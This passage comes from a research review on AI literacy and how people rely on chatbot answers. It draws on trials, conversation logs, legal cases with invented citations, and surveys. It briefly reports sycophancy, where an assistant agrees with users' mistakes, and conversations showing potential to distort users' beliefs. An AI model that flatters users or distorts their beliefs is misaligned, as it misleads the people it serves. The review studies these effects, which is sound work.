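*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found a similar limit. Sixty people solved survival problems by ranking options, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after training in how to write prompts. The training was either general or focused on sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with users even when they are mistaken. The assistant's advice improved after the training because it copied fewer of the users' mistakes. But errors still spread through the conversations, and the researchers concluded that training users may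 not be enough.

The training changed the advice people received. Because that advice would contain fewer errors, people would act on fewer errors even if they were no better at recognizing them. A researcher who counted only final mistakes could easily take that reduction for better judgement.

Future courses could teach more specific habits. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 77 people used a language model for tasks such as planning a trip. Researchers had added plausible falsehoods to the model's answers. People who accepted few of the falsehoods read the task carefully before starting and looked closely at particular passages, while those who accepted many skipped that reading and copied whole paragraphs. A workshop could teach the careful readers' habits, but those readers may have caught more errors because they were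 more motivated or knew more, in which case the habits would help others less.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. The doctors had far more instruction than the students or online participants in any of these trials. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual sources. For 22 randomly chosen doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

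Doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered scores by 14 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 20). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. Only half the recommendations in the flawed set contained errors, so the average loss of 14 points implies a loss of about 28 points on each affected case, if the errors did no harm on the other three cases. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of doctors in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

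The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course. The course halved the loss if untrained doctors would have lost 28 points on average from the same errors, but made no difference if they would have lost 14. To find out which is true, researchers would need to give sound and flawed advice to untrained doctors too.

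A companion trial also did not measure the effect of training. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 trained doctors, of whom 58 finished, worked on up to six cases either with a language model or with only their usual sources. Doctors with the model scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%, and both groups took about the same time per case. The researchers see this as support for AI education. But both groups had received the education, so the 29-point difference measures the effect of access to the model among trained doctors, and untrained doctors might have gained just as much.

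The language model on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. The doctors must have rejected or overlooked a lot of good advice, so a course that only made them more suspicious might have lowered their scores. But LUMS, the lead researcher's university, reports that doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases. In those cases, the model seems to have missed warning signs or relevant facts about the patient's situation. Doctors would have beaten the model overall if they had known which cases those were and followed the model in the rest.

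Medical students had the same difficulty in Hayden, Blanco and colleagues' *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026). After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, 185 second-year students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and did not change for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse said the AI had influenced them more than students whose accuracy stayed the same said it had. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether their answers had improved. This study also had no group without the lecture.

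*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* found that showing accuracy ratings on the screen raised scores by 7.6 points among doctors who had already completed AI training, so the training had left room for improvement.

### More suspicion or better judgement

More suspicion raises c, and better judgement raises d′. Three of the trials reported the acceptance rates needed to calculate both. The French workshop's figures are for prompts, because the researchers did not record which of the chatbot's answers students accepted.

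| Trial | Group | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru (answers) | Four-minute lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| | No lesson | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Peters and Scharlau (advice) | Told to be skeptical | 85.1% | 44.2% | 1.19 | −0.45 |
| | Neutral instructions | 85.9% | 46.0% | 1.17 | −0.49 |
| Clerc and colleagues (prompts) | Two-hour workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 0.62 | −0.35 |
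| | No workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 0.38 | −0.62 |

Facts about ChatGPT made the Estonian students more reluctant to accept its answers and, if anything, worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The call for skepticism had little effect on either. After the French workshop, students were more reluctant to accept a suggested prompt. They were also better at telling good prompts from weak ones, but that improvement could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues calculated d′, a measure of this ability, for each student and found averages of 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it (p = .150).

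The order of the results fits the calibration account, in which knowledge helps when people can do something specific with it. A warning gives them nothing to look for, and an explanation of how language models work gives them a reason for doubt but little guidance on what to doubt. In the workshop, students practiced spotting missing information in prompts and were then tested on such prompts. Ayre and colleagues' lessons also gave people a specific rule, and participants applied it to the risky questions without avoiding the safe ones.

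The workshop also lasted about 28 times as long as the Estonian lesson, so its better results may reflect the extra time. A fair comparison of the methods would give some people two hours of facts about AI and others two hours of practice, then test both groups on the same mix of right and wrong answers. It would also test them again months later. Clerc and colleagues waited only two days, and Puppart and Aru tested students immediately.

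The results of such a trial also depend on how many of the AI's answers are wrong. Half of ChatGPT's answers in the Estonian puzzles were wrong, which makes suspicion look more useful than it would be with a better system. Taken at face value, the differences between the two groups mean that the lesson led students to reject about 9 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones for every 100 they saw. If only 5 answers in 100 had been wrong and students had rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the lesson would have led them to reject about 17 more right answers in every 100, and one more wrong answer in nearly 300.

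## Conversation logs and court filings: reliance outside the laboratory

In laboratory tasks, researchers know which of the AI's answers are wrong. They don't have this information for the answers people get at home or at work, so they study reliance there through records, mainly saved conversations and, when reliance leads to legal trouble, court decisions. In saved conversations, users visibly question only a minority of answers. Court decisions show that both lawyers and people without legal training have relied on cases that AI invented. These records almost never include a measure of AI literacy, so they don't show whether literacy improves how people rely on AI.

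### How often users question a chatbot

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) paired each of 489,283 chatbot answers with the user's next message. The conversations came from ShareChat, which contains chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly, and WildChat, which contains chats from ChatGPT users who had opted in.

A language model then classified the users' messages as checking, challenging or accepting. Checking messages asked for evidence, reasons or confirmation ("What is your source?"), and challenging messages disputed the answer or offered a correction. In accepting messages, the user carried on without visible doubt. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the messages, including unrelated replies and replies to answers that made no checkable claim.

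Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 cases. One person reviewed a sample of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of the "check" labels and 92% of the "challenge" labels. Nobody estimated how many checks and challenges the model had missed, so the true share could be higher.

The next table shows how much more common each reaction was, relative to acceptance, when an answer had a particular feature. A value of 1 means no difference.

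| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Contains a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Suggests checking or confirming | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |

These features may not have prompted the doubts. A hard question may produce a hesitant answer and also give the user more reason to question it, and a chatbot may include a web address because the user has already asked for a source. Still, the small figures for uncertainty are consistent with the weak effects of one-line warnings in trials.

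The answers often gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or another authority (perhaps 21% after allowing for false matches), but only 1.3% of the answers contained a web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved.

Doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five usable replies, users checked or challenged at least about 71% of answers. These conversations made up 14% of those that began with a request for technical help and 5% of those that began with a writing task, but topic explains little of the concentration. Differences between conversations accounted for 21% of the variation in checking and challenging, and 18% after adjustment for topic, model and other characteristics. Some of the skeptical conversations might be due to more AI-literate users, users who knew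 the subject well, or a chatbot that kept making mistakes.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found less checking among users of Claude, the company's own chatbot. It covers 9,830 conversations with several exchanges from one week in January 2026. Users checked facts in 8.7% of them, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% and noticed that it might lack context in 20.3%. The gap between 8.7% and Biswas and Lin's 28.7% understates the difference, because Anthropic counted whole conversations, which gave users several chances to check. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies defined checking. Biswas and Lin included every correction or alternative that a user proposed, while Anthropic counted only checks on "facts and claims that matter".

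Anthropic also found that users checked facts in 5.5% of conversations in which Claude had made something, such as a document or a piece of code, compared with 9.2% of the others. A polished document may make people less careful. But some users may have tested the code by running it, which is a better check than asking Claude whether it is right but does not appear in the logs.

### Checking outside the conversation

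If the man with the headache reads the chatbot's answer and takes the painkiller without typing anything more, Biswas and Lin's data leave him out, because they include only answers that received a reply. His message counts as accepting even if he rings the pharmacist before asking the chatbot how many tablets to take. A log that shows no sign of checking is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance.

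Many keen users seem to check an AI's work outside the conversation. Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026) used an AI interviewer to question 129 people who had signed up for the company's AI courses. Of these, 51% described comparing Claude's work with something external, such as source documents, test results or a colleague's opinion. Sixty-two people named an obstacle to judging the work, most often a lack of subject knowledge, though Anthropic had expected it to be time pressure. The prominence of subject knowledge agrees with the laboratory evidence that skill in the subject matters more than knowledge of AI, but the participants were volunteers describing their own habits, and most used AI every day.

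Other users report even more checking. In the survey for *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of participants said they always verify factual content, but only 8.7% of the Claude conversations contained a fact check. People may check elsewhere, or they may overstate how often they check.

Browsing records show which pages people visit after a search. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that an AI system writes above the search results. People clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

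People rarely opened the cited sources, at least right away. Many of the answers may not have been worth checking. Some may have compared the summary with the text of the other results without clicking.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users occasionally returned to a conversation to report what they had done, and some had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 showed potential for severe distortion of beliefs. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that people are relying on a chatbot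 appropriately.

Logs can show how long someone has used a chatbot, but this is an imperfect measure of literacy. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that more experienced users were more likely to get successful responses from Claude. They may have learned to use it better, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using it, so that the remaining users were the more successful ones.

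### Students using ChatGPT on a quiz

A log is more informative when researchers can judge the chatbot's answers and see what the user did with them. For *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), Zheng, Hao and colleagues gave university students access to ChatGPT-4 during short quizzes in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health in autumn 2023, when the tool was new to many of them. The study covers 315 conversations, each about one quiz problem, by 182 students.

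For each conversation, another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether ChatGPT's answer was factually correct, whether it addressed the student's question and whether the student followed it. Teaching assistants graded the final answers.

| ChatGPT's answer | Followed, final answer right | Followed, final answer wrong | Not followed, final answer right | Not followed, final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
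| Correct and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 | 212 |
| Correct but irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 | 47 |
| Wrong | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 | 56 |

Students ignored a correct and relevant answer from ChatGPT 81 times and followed a wrong one 30 times. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the students did not over-rely on ChatGPT, after comparing the 46 cases in which a student ignored good advice and got the problem wrong with the far fewer in which a student followed bad advice and got it wrong.

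However, the rate of over-reliance was higher than the rate of under-reliance. Students followed 54% of ChatGPT's wrong answers (over-reliance) and ignored 38% of its correct and relevant ones (under-reliance). They had many more chances to under-rely because ChatGPT gave almost four times as many correct and relevant answers as wrong ones. The over-reliance rate was well below the 86% in the Python experiment, where students couldn't avoid seeing the chatbot's advice.

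Students followed 62% of the correct and relevant answers, eight percentage points more than the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. Because there were so few wrong answers, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −6 to +23 points, so the students may have distinguished good answers from bad ones moderately well or not at all.

The labels may also hide some of the students' judgement. Students who followed wrong advice reached the right answer in 17 of 30 cases, a slightly higher share than those who followed good advice (65 of 131). One reason could be that the researchers counted self-contradictory answers as wrong. In one conversation, ChatGPT gave both −617.00 and −618.67 for the same calculation. The second figure is correct, so a student who chose it would have been counted as following wrong advice despite getting the right result. GPT-4o's labels also matched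 human judgements only slightly more than 85% of the time in a small test.

"Following" is hard to define too. In one physics problem, ChatGPT gave the correct formula for entropy, heat divided by temperature. The student divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently using degrees Celsius where the formula needs kelvins. Under the definitions in the paper's table, this would count as following good advice but failing to apply it, yet the paper's explanation of the example describes the student as not following the advice.

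Irrelevant answers from ChatGPT were a bigger problem than false ones that students believed. Students gave a wrong final answer after 40 of the 47 correct but irrelevant answers, compared with 13 cases in which they followed a wrong answer from ChatGPT and failed. Some students had asked about "this" problem without telling ChatGPT what it was. Practice in writing prompts, as in the French workshop, might have helped them more than a lesson in skepticism.

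### Invented cases in court

Court filings provide the best-documented examples of over-reliance with serious consequences. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) describes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has since built the main public database of such incidents. It listed 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

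The database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on false material from AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Most involve invented cases, but others involve false quotations or bad evidence. In one Dutch tax appeal, the problem was a ChatGPT list of cars supposedly comparable to a Ferrari.

Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve lawyers. In October, the legal AI company Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries, of which 587, or about 40%, involved a lawyer.

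In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a man representing himself in an American appeal filed a brief in which at least 22 of the 24 cited cases were invented. The court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 in damages. He said he had hired an online consultant, supposedly a lawyer, who used AI to write the brief. The case is therefore not evidence of how well he understood AI, and he may not have known he was relying on it.

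The lawyer in *In re Dayal*, an Australian case from the same year, gave the court a list of authorities from an AI tool built into his firm's software. He admitted that he had not checked the list. The court accepted his apology but referred him to the regulator, which barred him from running his own practice and put him under supervision for two years. His legal training should have made the list easy to check, but it didn't help because he didn't try to check it.

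People who are familiar with AI don't always check its output. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses a Delaware lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed invented quotations from real cases. After learning of the error, he removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. Chairing the subcommittee doesn't prove he was AI literate, though, and one case can't show how often people like him check their work.

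The 60–40 split in the United States can't show whether lawyers check more carefully than people representing themselves, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group makes. The rate of recorded failures among people representing themselves would be six times the lawyers' rate if they made 20% of those filings, and equal to it if they made 60%.

The trend over time is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better AI tools for most of the decline and thinks the total is small, "all things considered". The number of recorded cases can be written as

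N = F × p × m × d,

where F is the number of AI-assisted filings, p is the share in which the AI invented something, m is the share of those inventions that the author missed, and d is the share of the resulting bad filings that a court discussed in a decision. Between the first and third quarters, N fell by 19%. Suppose that F rose by 20%, better tools cut p by half and d stayed the same. Then m must have risen by about 36%, which means that authors were missing more of the errors even as the number of cases fell.

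The share of AI citation errors that courts notice may have changed too. Hicks points out that AI can cite a real case for a point the case doesn't support, which is harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist. Recent quarters may also look low because some decisions reach the database late.

A better study would take a random sample of filings, find out which authors had used AI, test their AI literacy and check every citation. A tool from Hicks's organization, the nonprofit Free Law Project, could help with the checking by comparing citations with more than 18 million in its records and flagging those it can't find. But the study would still miss under-reliance, because a useful case that AI found and the author rejected would not appear in the filing.

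## Who has AI literacy and who uses AI

Younger and more educated people tend to know more about AI and use it more, but knowledge and use don't always go together. American women are now almost as likely as men to use a chatbot, yet they are less likely to report access to AI training at work. Nearly all British undergraduates use AI, but only about half feel that teaching staff are helping them develop the skills for it. Researchers know much more about use than about literacy because statistical offices regularly ask large samples whether they have used AI, but few national surveys test what people understand about it.

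### Knowledge of AI before and after ChatGPT

*Artificial intelligence and the dawn of an algorithmic divide* (Eder and Sjøvaag, 2024) analyzes a survey of 1,090 people across Germany from January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT. Interviewers asked each person how much they knew about either AI or algorithms. Of the 545 people who answered about AI, 88% had heard of it, but 35% said they knew little or nothing about it. A quarter of those over 75 had never heard the term. Among people with higher education, 26% said they knew a lot about AI, about twice the share in the whole group. Women were more likely than men to say they knew little or nothing (42% versus 28%). Because people rated their own knowledge, some of these gaps may reflect differences in modesty.

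*The artificial intelligence divide* (Wang, Boerman and colleagues, 2024) reports a Dutch survey from June 2021 that tested 1,088 people with four true-or-false statements about AI in online news and entertainment, such as the false claim that websites show everyone the same content. Participants also rated their own skills, such as finding the settings that turn off personalization, and said how much they liked AI choosing content for them. Latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding clusters of people with similar answers, identified five groups.

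| Group | Share of sample | Right answers (of 4) | Self-rated skill (1–5) | Liking for AI-chosen content (1–5) | Average age | High education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average users | 43.9% | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 49 | 47% |
| Expert advocates | 24.7% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 42 | 59% |
| Expert skeptics | 15.2% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 56 | 45% |
| Unskilled skeptics | 9.3% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 62 | 23% |
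| Neutral unskilled | 6.8% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 58 | 35% |

The two unskilled groups made up 16% of the sample, and their members were older and less educated than average users. After adjustment for age, gender and self-rated privacy skills, the odds of being an unskilled skeptic rather than an average user were 3.4 times as high for people with low education as for highly educated people, and the odds of being in the neutral unskilled group were 2.5 times as high.

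Neither unskilled group was keen on AI. The unskilled skeptics gave it the lowest possible rating, while the neutral unskilled liked it about as much as average users. Across the whole sample, people who knew more liked AI-chosen content slightly more (correlation 0.19), whereas Tully and colleagues mostly found that people who knew more were less receptive to AI. But a feed that recommends films and a chatbot that writes a birthday song are very different uses of AI, and people may like one and not the other.

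The groups differed less clearly than their names suggest. The "expert skeptics" knew no more than average users and rated their skills about the same, so only their dislike of AI set them apart. The unskilled skeptics chose the lowest option for nearly all nine statements about skills and liking, so some of them may have ticked the same box all the way down. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,425 other people five months later, they found both unskilled groups and the expert skeptics again, but not the other two groups.

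*Digital Competence of Dutch people based on skills, knowledge and performance* (van Oosten, Korderijnk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a newer Dutch survey that also covers chatbots. Around the end of 2024, 2,417 people aged 10 to 94 took part. Most belonged to an online panel, but 261 came from a postal sample in neighborhoods where many people have less education or a migration background. The questionnaire, DigIQ2.0, combines self-ratings with knowledge questions and practical tasks.

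People often overrated their ordinary digital skills. They rated their ability to find information online at 4.7 out of 5, and 96% could enter a Google search, but only 38% knew how to limit the results to Dutch sources. They gave themselves 4.6 for knowing what not to share online, yet only 37% could say which photos they needed permission to post.

For AI, both confidence and knowledge were low. People rated their skills with AI at about 2.5 out of 5. When tested, 63% knew that searching many websites doesn't make a chatbot's answers reliable, and 64% knew that it can answer the same question differently each time. Only 42% knew that someone else might get access to what they type into it. This matters for health questions, because someone who takes blood-pressure tablets has to mention them to get a useful answer about painkillers.

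Van Oosten and colleagues conclude that the Dutch generally judge their AI skills realistically. That may be true of the average but not of individuals, because the average would look realistic even if half the population were overconfident and the other half too modest. To find out, researchers would have to compare each person's confidence with their score.

The test results varied a lot with age and education. The table shows scores on the 31 knowledge questions, which cover digital topics in general, and the share of people who could tell which of four photos AI had generated.

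| Group | Knowledge questions right (of 31) | Recognized the AI photos |
|---|---|---|
| Age 10–14 | 18.8 | 42% |
| Age 15–18 | 22.5 | 59% |
| Age 19–25 | 24.6 | 80% |
| Age 26–40 | 24.1 | 71% |
| Age 41–65 | 21.7 | 40% |
| Age 66 and over | 17.8 | 25% |
| Low education | 18.1 | 29% |
| Middle education | 20.9 | 42% |
| High education | 24.1 | 69% |

Knowledge peaked among young adults, and children did only slightly better than pensioners, so growing up with the technology doesn't seem to be enough to understand it. When asked to pick the one real photo from a set of four, the other three being AI-generated, people aged 66 and over did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. Migration background made hardly any difference to digital knowledge or confidence.

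The age and education gaps overlap, because children haven't finished school and older Dutch people tend to have less schooling. The photo task will also become outdated quickly as image generators improve, and recognizing a fake photo is a different skill from spotting a false statement about medicines.

Practice may explain part of the age gap. In *Who Did AI Leave Behind?*, Čavar, Brezovec and Dubreta (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 500 people in Croatia. Self-rated knowledge of AI tools was 3.4 out of 5 among people aged 15 to 24 and 2.4 among those aged 55 and over. Frequency of AI use was the most consistent predictor of people's answers, including their self-rated knowledge. But people who already feel competent may also be more willing to use AI, so the survey can't show how much people learn from using it.

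### Use by education and age

The best figures on use come from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, which surveys people aged 16 to 74. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, reports that 32.7% of people in the EU used a generative AI tool in 2025. Among people with high education, such as a university degree, 49.0% had used one in the last three months, compared with 25.7% of those with medium education and 22.3% of those with low education. Age mattered at least as much, with 63.8% of people aged 16 to 24 using AI.

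These figures probably understate the gap among people who have finished their education. Eurostat classifies people by the highest level they have completed, so a 16-year-old who uses ChatGPT for homework counts as having low education. In Czechia, 47% of people with low education used generative AI, compared with 35% of the whole population, most likely because many of them were still at school. The EU figure of 22.3% combines teenagers who use AI heavily with older adults who presumably use it much less.

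Watanabe compared the education gap in generative AI use with the gap in internet use when the internet was about as common as generative AI was in 2025, to find out whether the AI gap is unusually large. In Austria, for example, 39% of people used generative AI in 2025, and 41% used the internet in 2003. The gap between people with high and low education was 26 percentage points for AI (54% versus 28%) and 57 points for the internet (79% versus 22%).

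Watanabe could match 16 countries in this way. The median education gap was 56.4 points for internet use and 28.6 points for generative AI use, and the AI gap was smaller in 15 of the 16 countries. Highly educated people were about 2.8 times as likely as people with low education to use AI, compared with 3.9 times for the internet.

The 16 countries are mostly ones where the internet arrived late, so they are not typical of Europe. The comparison excludes Germany, France, Sweden and nine other EU members because, in the first year with usable data, their internet use was already well above their 2025 AI use.

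The size of the difference also depends on how Watanabe matched the years, because Europe now has more graduates. If 70% of graduates and 30% of everyone else use a technology, overall use is 36% when graduates make up 15% of the population and 44% when they make up 35%. A like-for-like comparison therefore requires an earlier internet year, when fewer people in every group were online and the gap in percentage points was smaller. Two checks that accounted for education in the matching, one covering seven countries and the other eight, gave a difference of only 10 to 12 points.

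The difference in relative terms is less certain still. It could be due to chance once the five countries matched to their first available internet figures are left out. The analysis plan is private, so readers also can't verify that Watanabe made it before seeing the results. Watanabe had already seen some of the figures and expected this outcome. The direction of the difference in points was the same in every check, including comparisons limited to people aged 25 to 54, so the direction is more believable than the size.

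One possible reason for a smaller gap is that getting online in 2004 usually meant paying for a computer and a connection, while most Europeans in 2025 could open a chatbot on a phone they already had. But people who were already online could also use internet banking without buying anything new, and Watanabe found no evidence that the education gap in internet banking was smaller than the gap in internet use. The comparison covers only whether people used AI in the last three months, not how well they used it.

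### Gender

The gender gap in trying chatbots has almost closed in the United States. According to WomenTech Network, the Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 47% of women and 50% of men had used one, compared with 28% and 39% two years earlier. Men were still more likely to use one every day (27% of men and 20% of women). The Persistent's *The AI Gender Gap Is Narrowing* reports that large differences remain in confidence, trust and how valuable people think AI is.

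Pew's figures are well below the 65% weekly use that Rainie and Anderson reported for May 2026. Use grew quickly that year, but three months of growth probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Comparing men and women within one poll is therefore safer than comparing results from different polls.

The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) compares Americans' self-reported AI use with desktop browsing records. In a survey of more than 5,000 adults, women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI, but the browsing records showed no statistically significant difference in whether men and women had ever used it. Among those who had, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on AI and women spent 2.9%. The survey and the records may differ because women underreport their use or men exaggerate theirs, but desktop records also miss phone use.

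In Italy, the gender gap in AI chatbot use grew with age. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults for *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025). Women aged 18 to 34 were 5 percentage points less likely than men of the same age to have used an AI chatbot in the past year. Among people aged 65 and over, the difference was 17 points. Both figures are adjusted for education, income, region and experience with other language tools, such as machine translation.

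It is much less clear whether women know less about AI, because most of the evidence comes from self-ratings. In the 2021 Dutch survey, men were more likely to be expert advocates, a group defined largely by self-rated skill, but men and women were about equally likely to belong to the unskilled groups. Among Italian users, AI training was associated with a gain in self-rated literacy, but the gain was about half as large for women as for men. Women may have learned less from the training, or learned as much and rated themselves more modestly. In Croatia, one question showed the opposite pattern, with men more likely than women to say they would struggle to master AI tools without help.

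### What people use AI for

Savoldi and colleagues asked users how often they turned to AI for six purposes. People with some AI training used it more often for learning, creating content and finding ideas, but not noticeably more for looking up information or for leisure. The analysis adjusted for age, gender, education, income, self-rated literacy and experience with other language tools.

The researchers see training as a way to help people use AI more productively. The survey supports a link between the two, but this may be partly because people who want to write or learn with AI have more reason to take a course in it. The survey also counted watching tutorials on one's own initiative as training, so some of the trained group were simply people with a strong interest in AI.

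Savoldi and colleagues describe looking up information as a more passive use than creating content, although they call this division exploratory. Passive uses can matter just as much, since a wrong answer about a headache could do someone more harm than a badly written email. About 24% of users in the survey asked AI for medical help. Users aged 65 and over looked up information more often than younger users did, and they also rated their AI literacy lowest.

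Participants volunteered after seeing the survey on social media, in messaging apps or in the news. As a result, 69% were graduates, compared with about 15% of the Italian population, and 80% had used an AI chatbot. Savoldi and colleagues argue that the real divides are probably wider, since even this well-educated sample had large gaps. That is plausible for adoption, because people without degrees who answer an online survey about AI are likely to be unusually interested in it. The results for training in a representative sample are harder to predict.

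The survey also included 373 people who did not use AI chatbots. About 40% of them didn't know about the tools or how to use them, while the other 60% preferred not to use them or saw no use for them. Non-use is therefore a poor measure of low literacy, since a person may understand AI well and choose not to use it.

### Country and language

Savoldi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people of lower socioeconomic status used chatbots more for entertainment. Comparisons between countries show almost the reverse. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) covers 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. The sample included up to 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories, all with at least five conversations. A language model classified the purpose of each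 conversation.

Users in poorer countries were more likely to rely on the chatbot mainly for schoolwork (a correlation of −0.64 with national income per person). Use for paid work was also more common in poorer countries, but the correlation was weaker (−0.38). Use for leisure was more common in richer countries (0.69).

This doesn't mean that poorer people use AI for more serious purposes. Early users in a poor country may be among its richest and best-educated people, and many may be students. Workers in rich countries may have paid for a different chatbot and kept the free one for fun. Daepp and Slaughter consider both explanations, and a third, that people's needs really differ, but their data can't distinguish between the three.

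Language also limits who can use AI well. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who mostly wrote to the chatbot in English was often larger than the estimated share of the population who know English, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally smaller. Fifteen language models averaged 65% on a knowledge test in European and American languages, 58% in Asian and Pacific ones and 41% in African ones. Few people wrote to the chatbot in the languages in which the models did badly, even when those languages had many speakers.

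Someone who speaks only a language that AI products support poorly may have to accept worse answers or do without AI, however much they know about how it works. Models have improved in many languages since 2024, so the gap may now be smaller. However, Daepp and Slaughter cite Microsoft estimates that AI adoption grew twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South in the second half of 2025.

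### Training at work and in education

Most people who use AI have had little or no training in it. In the global survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 61% of respondents had no AI training. In the Italian sample, where training included self-study, 51% of users and 76% of non-users had none. The national figures are probably higher, since the Italian sample was unusually well educated.

Access to training at work is also unequal. Employed women in the Shorenstein Center's survey were less likely than employed men to report AI training, mentoring or encouragement to use AI. Women and men who had this support used AI more and felt more confident with it. Employers may offer training mainly in jobs where people already use AI, so differences in occupation could explain some of the gap.

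More university students use AI than feel they are learning to use it well. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom. Of these students, 95% used AI in at least one way, counting tools such as Google Translate and Grammarly, and 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work. While 68% considered AI skills essential, only 48% felt that teaching staff were helping them develop those skills for their future careers. At least 47% therefore used AI without feeling that they got this help. Arts and humanities students were especially likely to feel unsupported.

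Stephenson and Armstrong also found differences by family background. Among students from households where the main earner had a managerial, professional or other office job, 59% used AI to generate text, compared with 51% of those from households where the main earner did manual work or was unemployed. About 20% of the better-off group and 13% of the other group used it to analyze data, and the difference for writing code was similar. Cost is unlikely to be the only reason, because ChatGPT has a free version. The two groups may also take different subjects, which would affect how much they need to code or analyze data.

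Cost matters more for paid versions. In Croatia, 56% of people disagreed that they could afford a subscription of about €25 a month. People may have nearly equal access to some form of AI but unequal access to the best models.

Family background may also affect what students learn informally. Anyogu and McEvoy, in *Ensuring AI literacy for all*, write that students whose parents discuss AI over dinner arrive at university with a confidence that an induction session can't provide. They cite a March 2026 report by Wonkhe, a British higher-education publication, in which students from private and grammar schools were nearly twice as likely as those from state schools and further-education colleges to say that AI helped them learn effectively. The gap was 32 percentage points, which implies that roughly two-thirds of the first group and one-third of the second said this. Privately educated students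 were also more confident in defending how they had used AI, perhaps because they use it better or only because they are more used to defending themselves.

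## Whether unequal literacy leads to unequal reliance

Older and less educated people tend to know less about AI, but that doesn't mean they accept more of its mistakes. They also use it less, which gives them fewer chances to be misled. There is good evidence that less advantaged groups stay away from AI and that people get worse answers in some languages. The evidence that these groups are worse at rejecting wrong answers is much weaker.

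### Counting the errors each group accepts

The number of errors a group accepts is the product of three factors:

errors accepted = questions asked × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers accepted.

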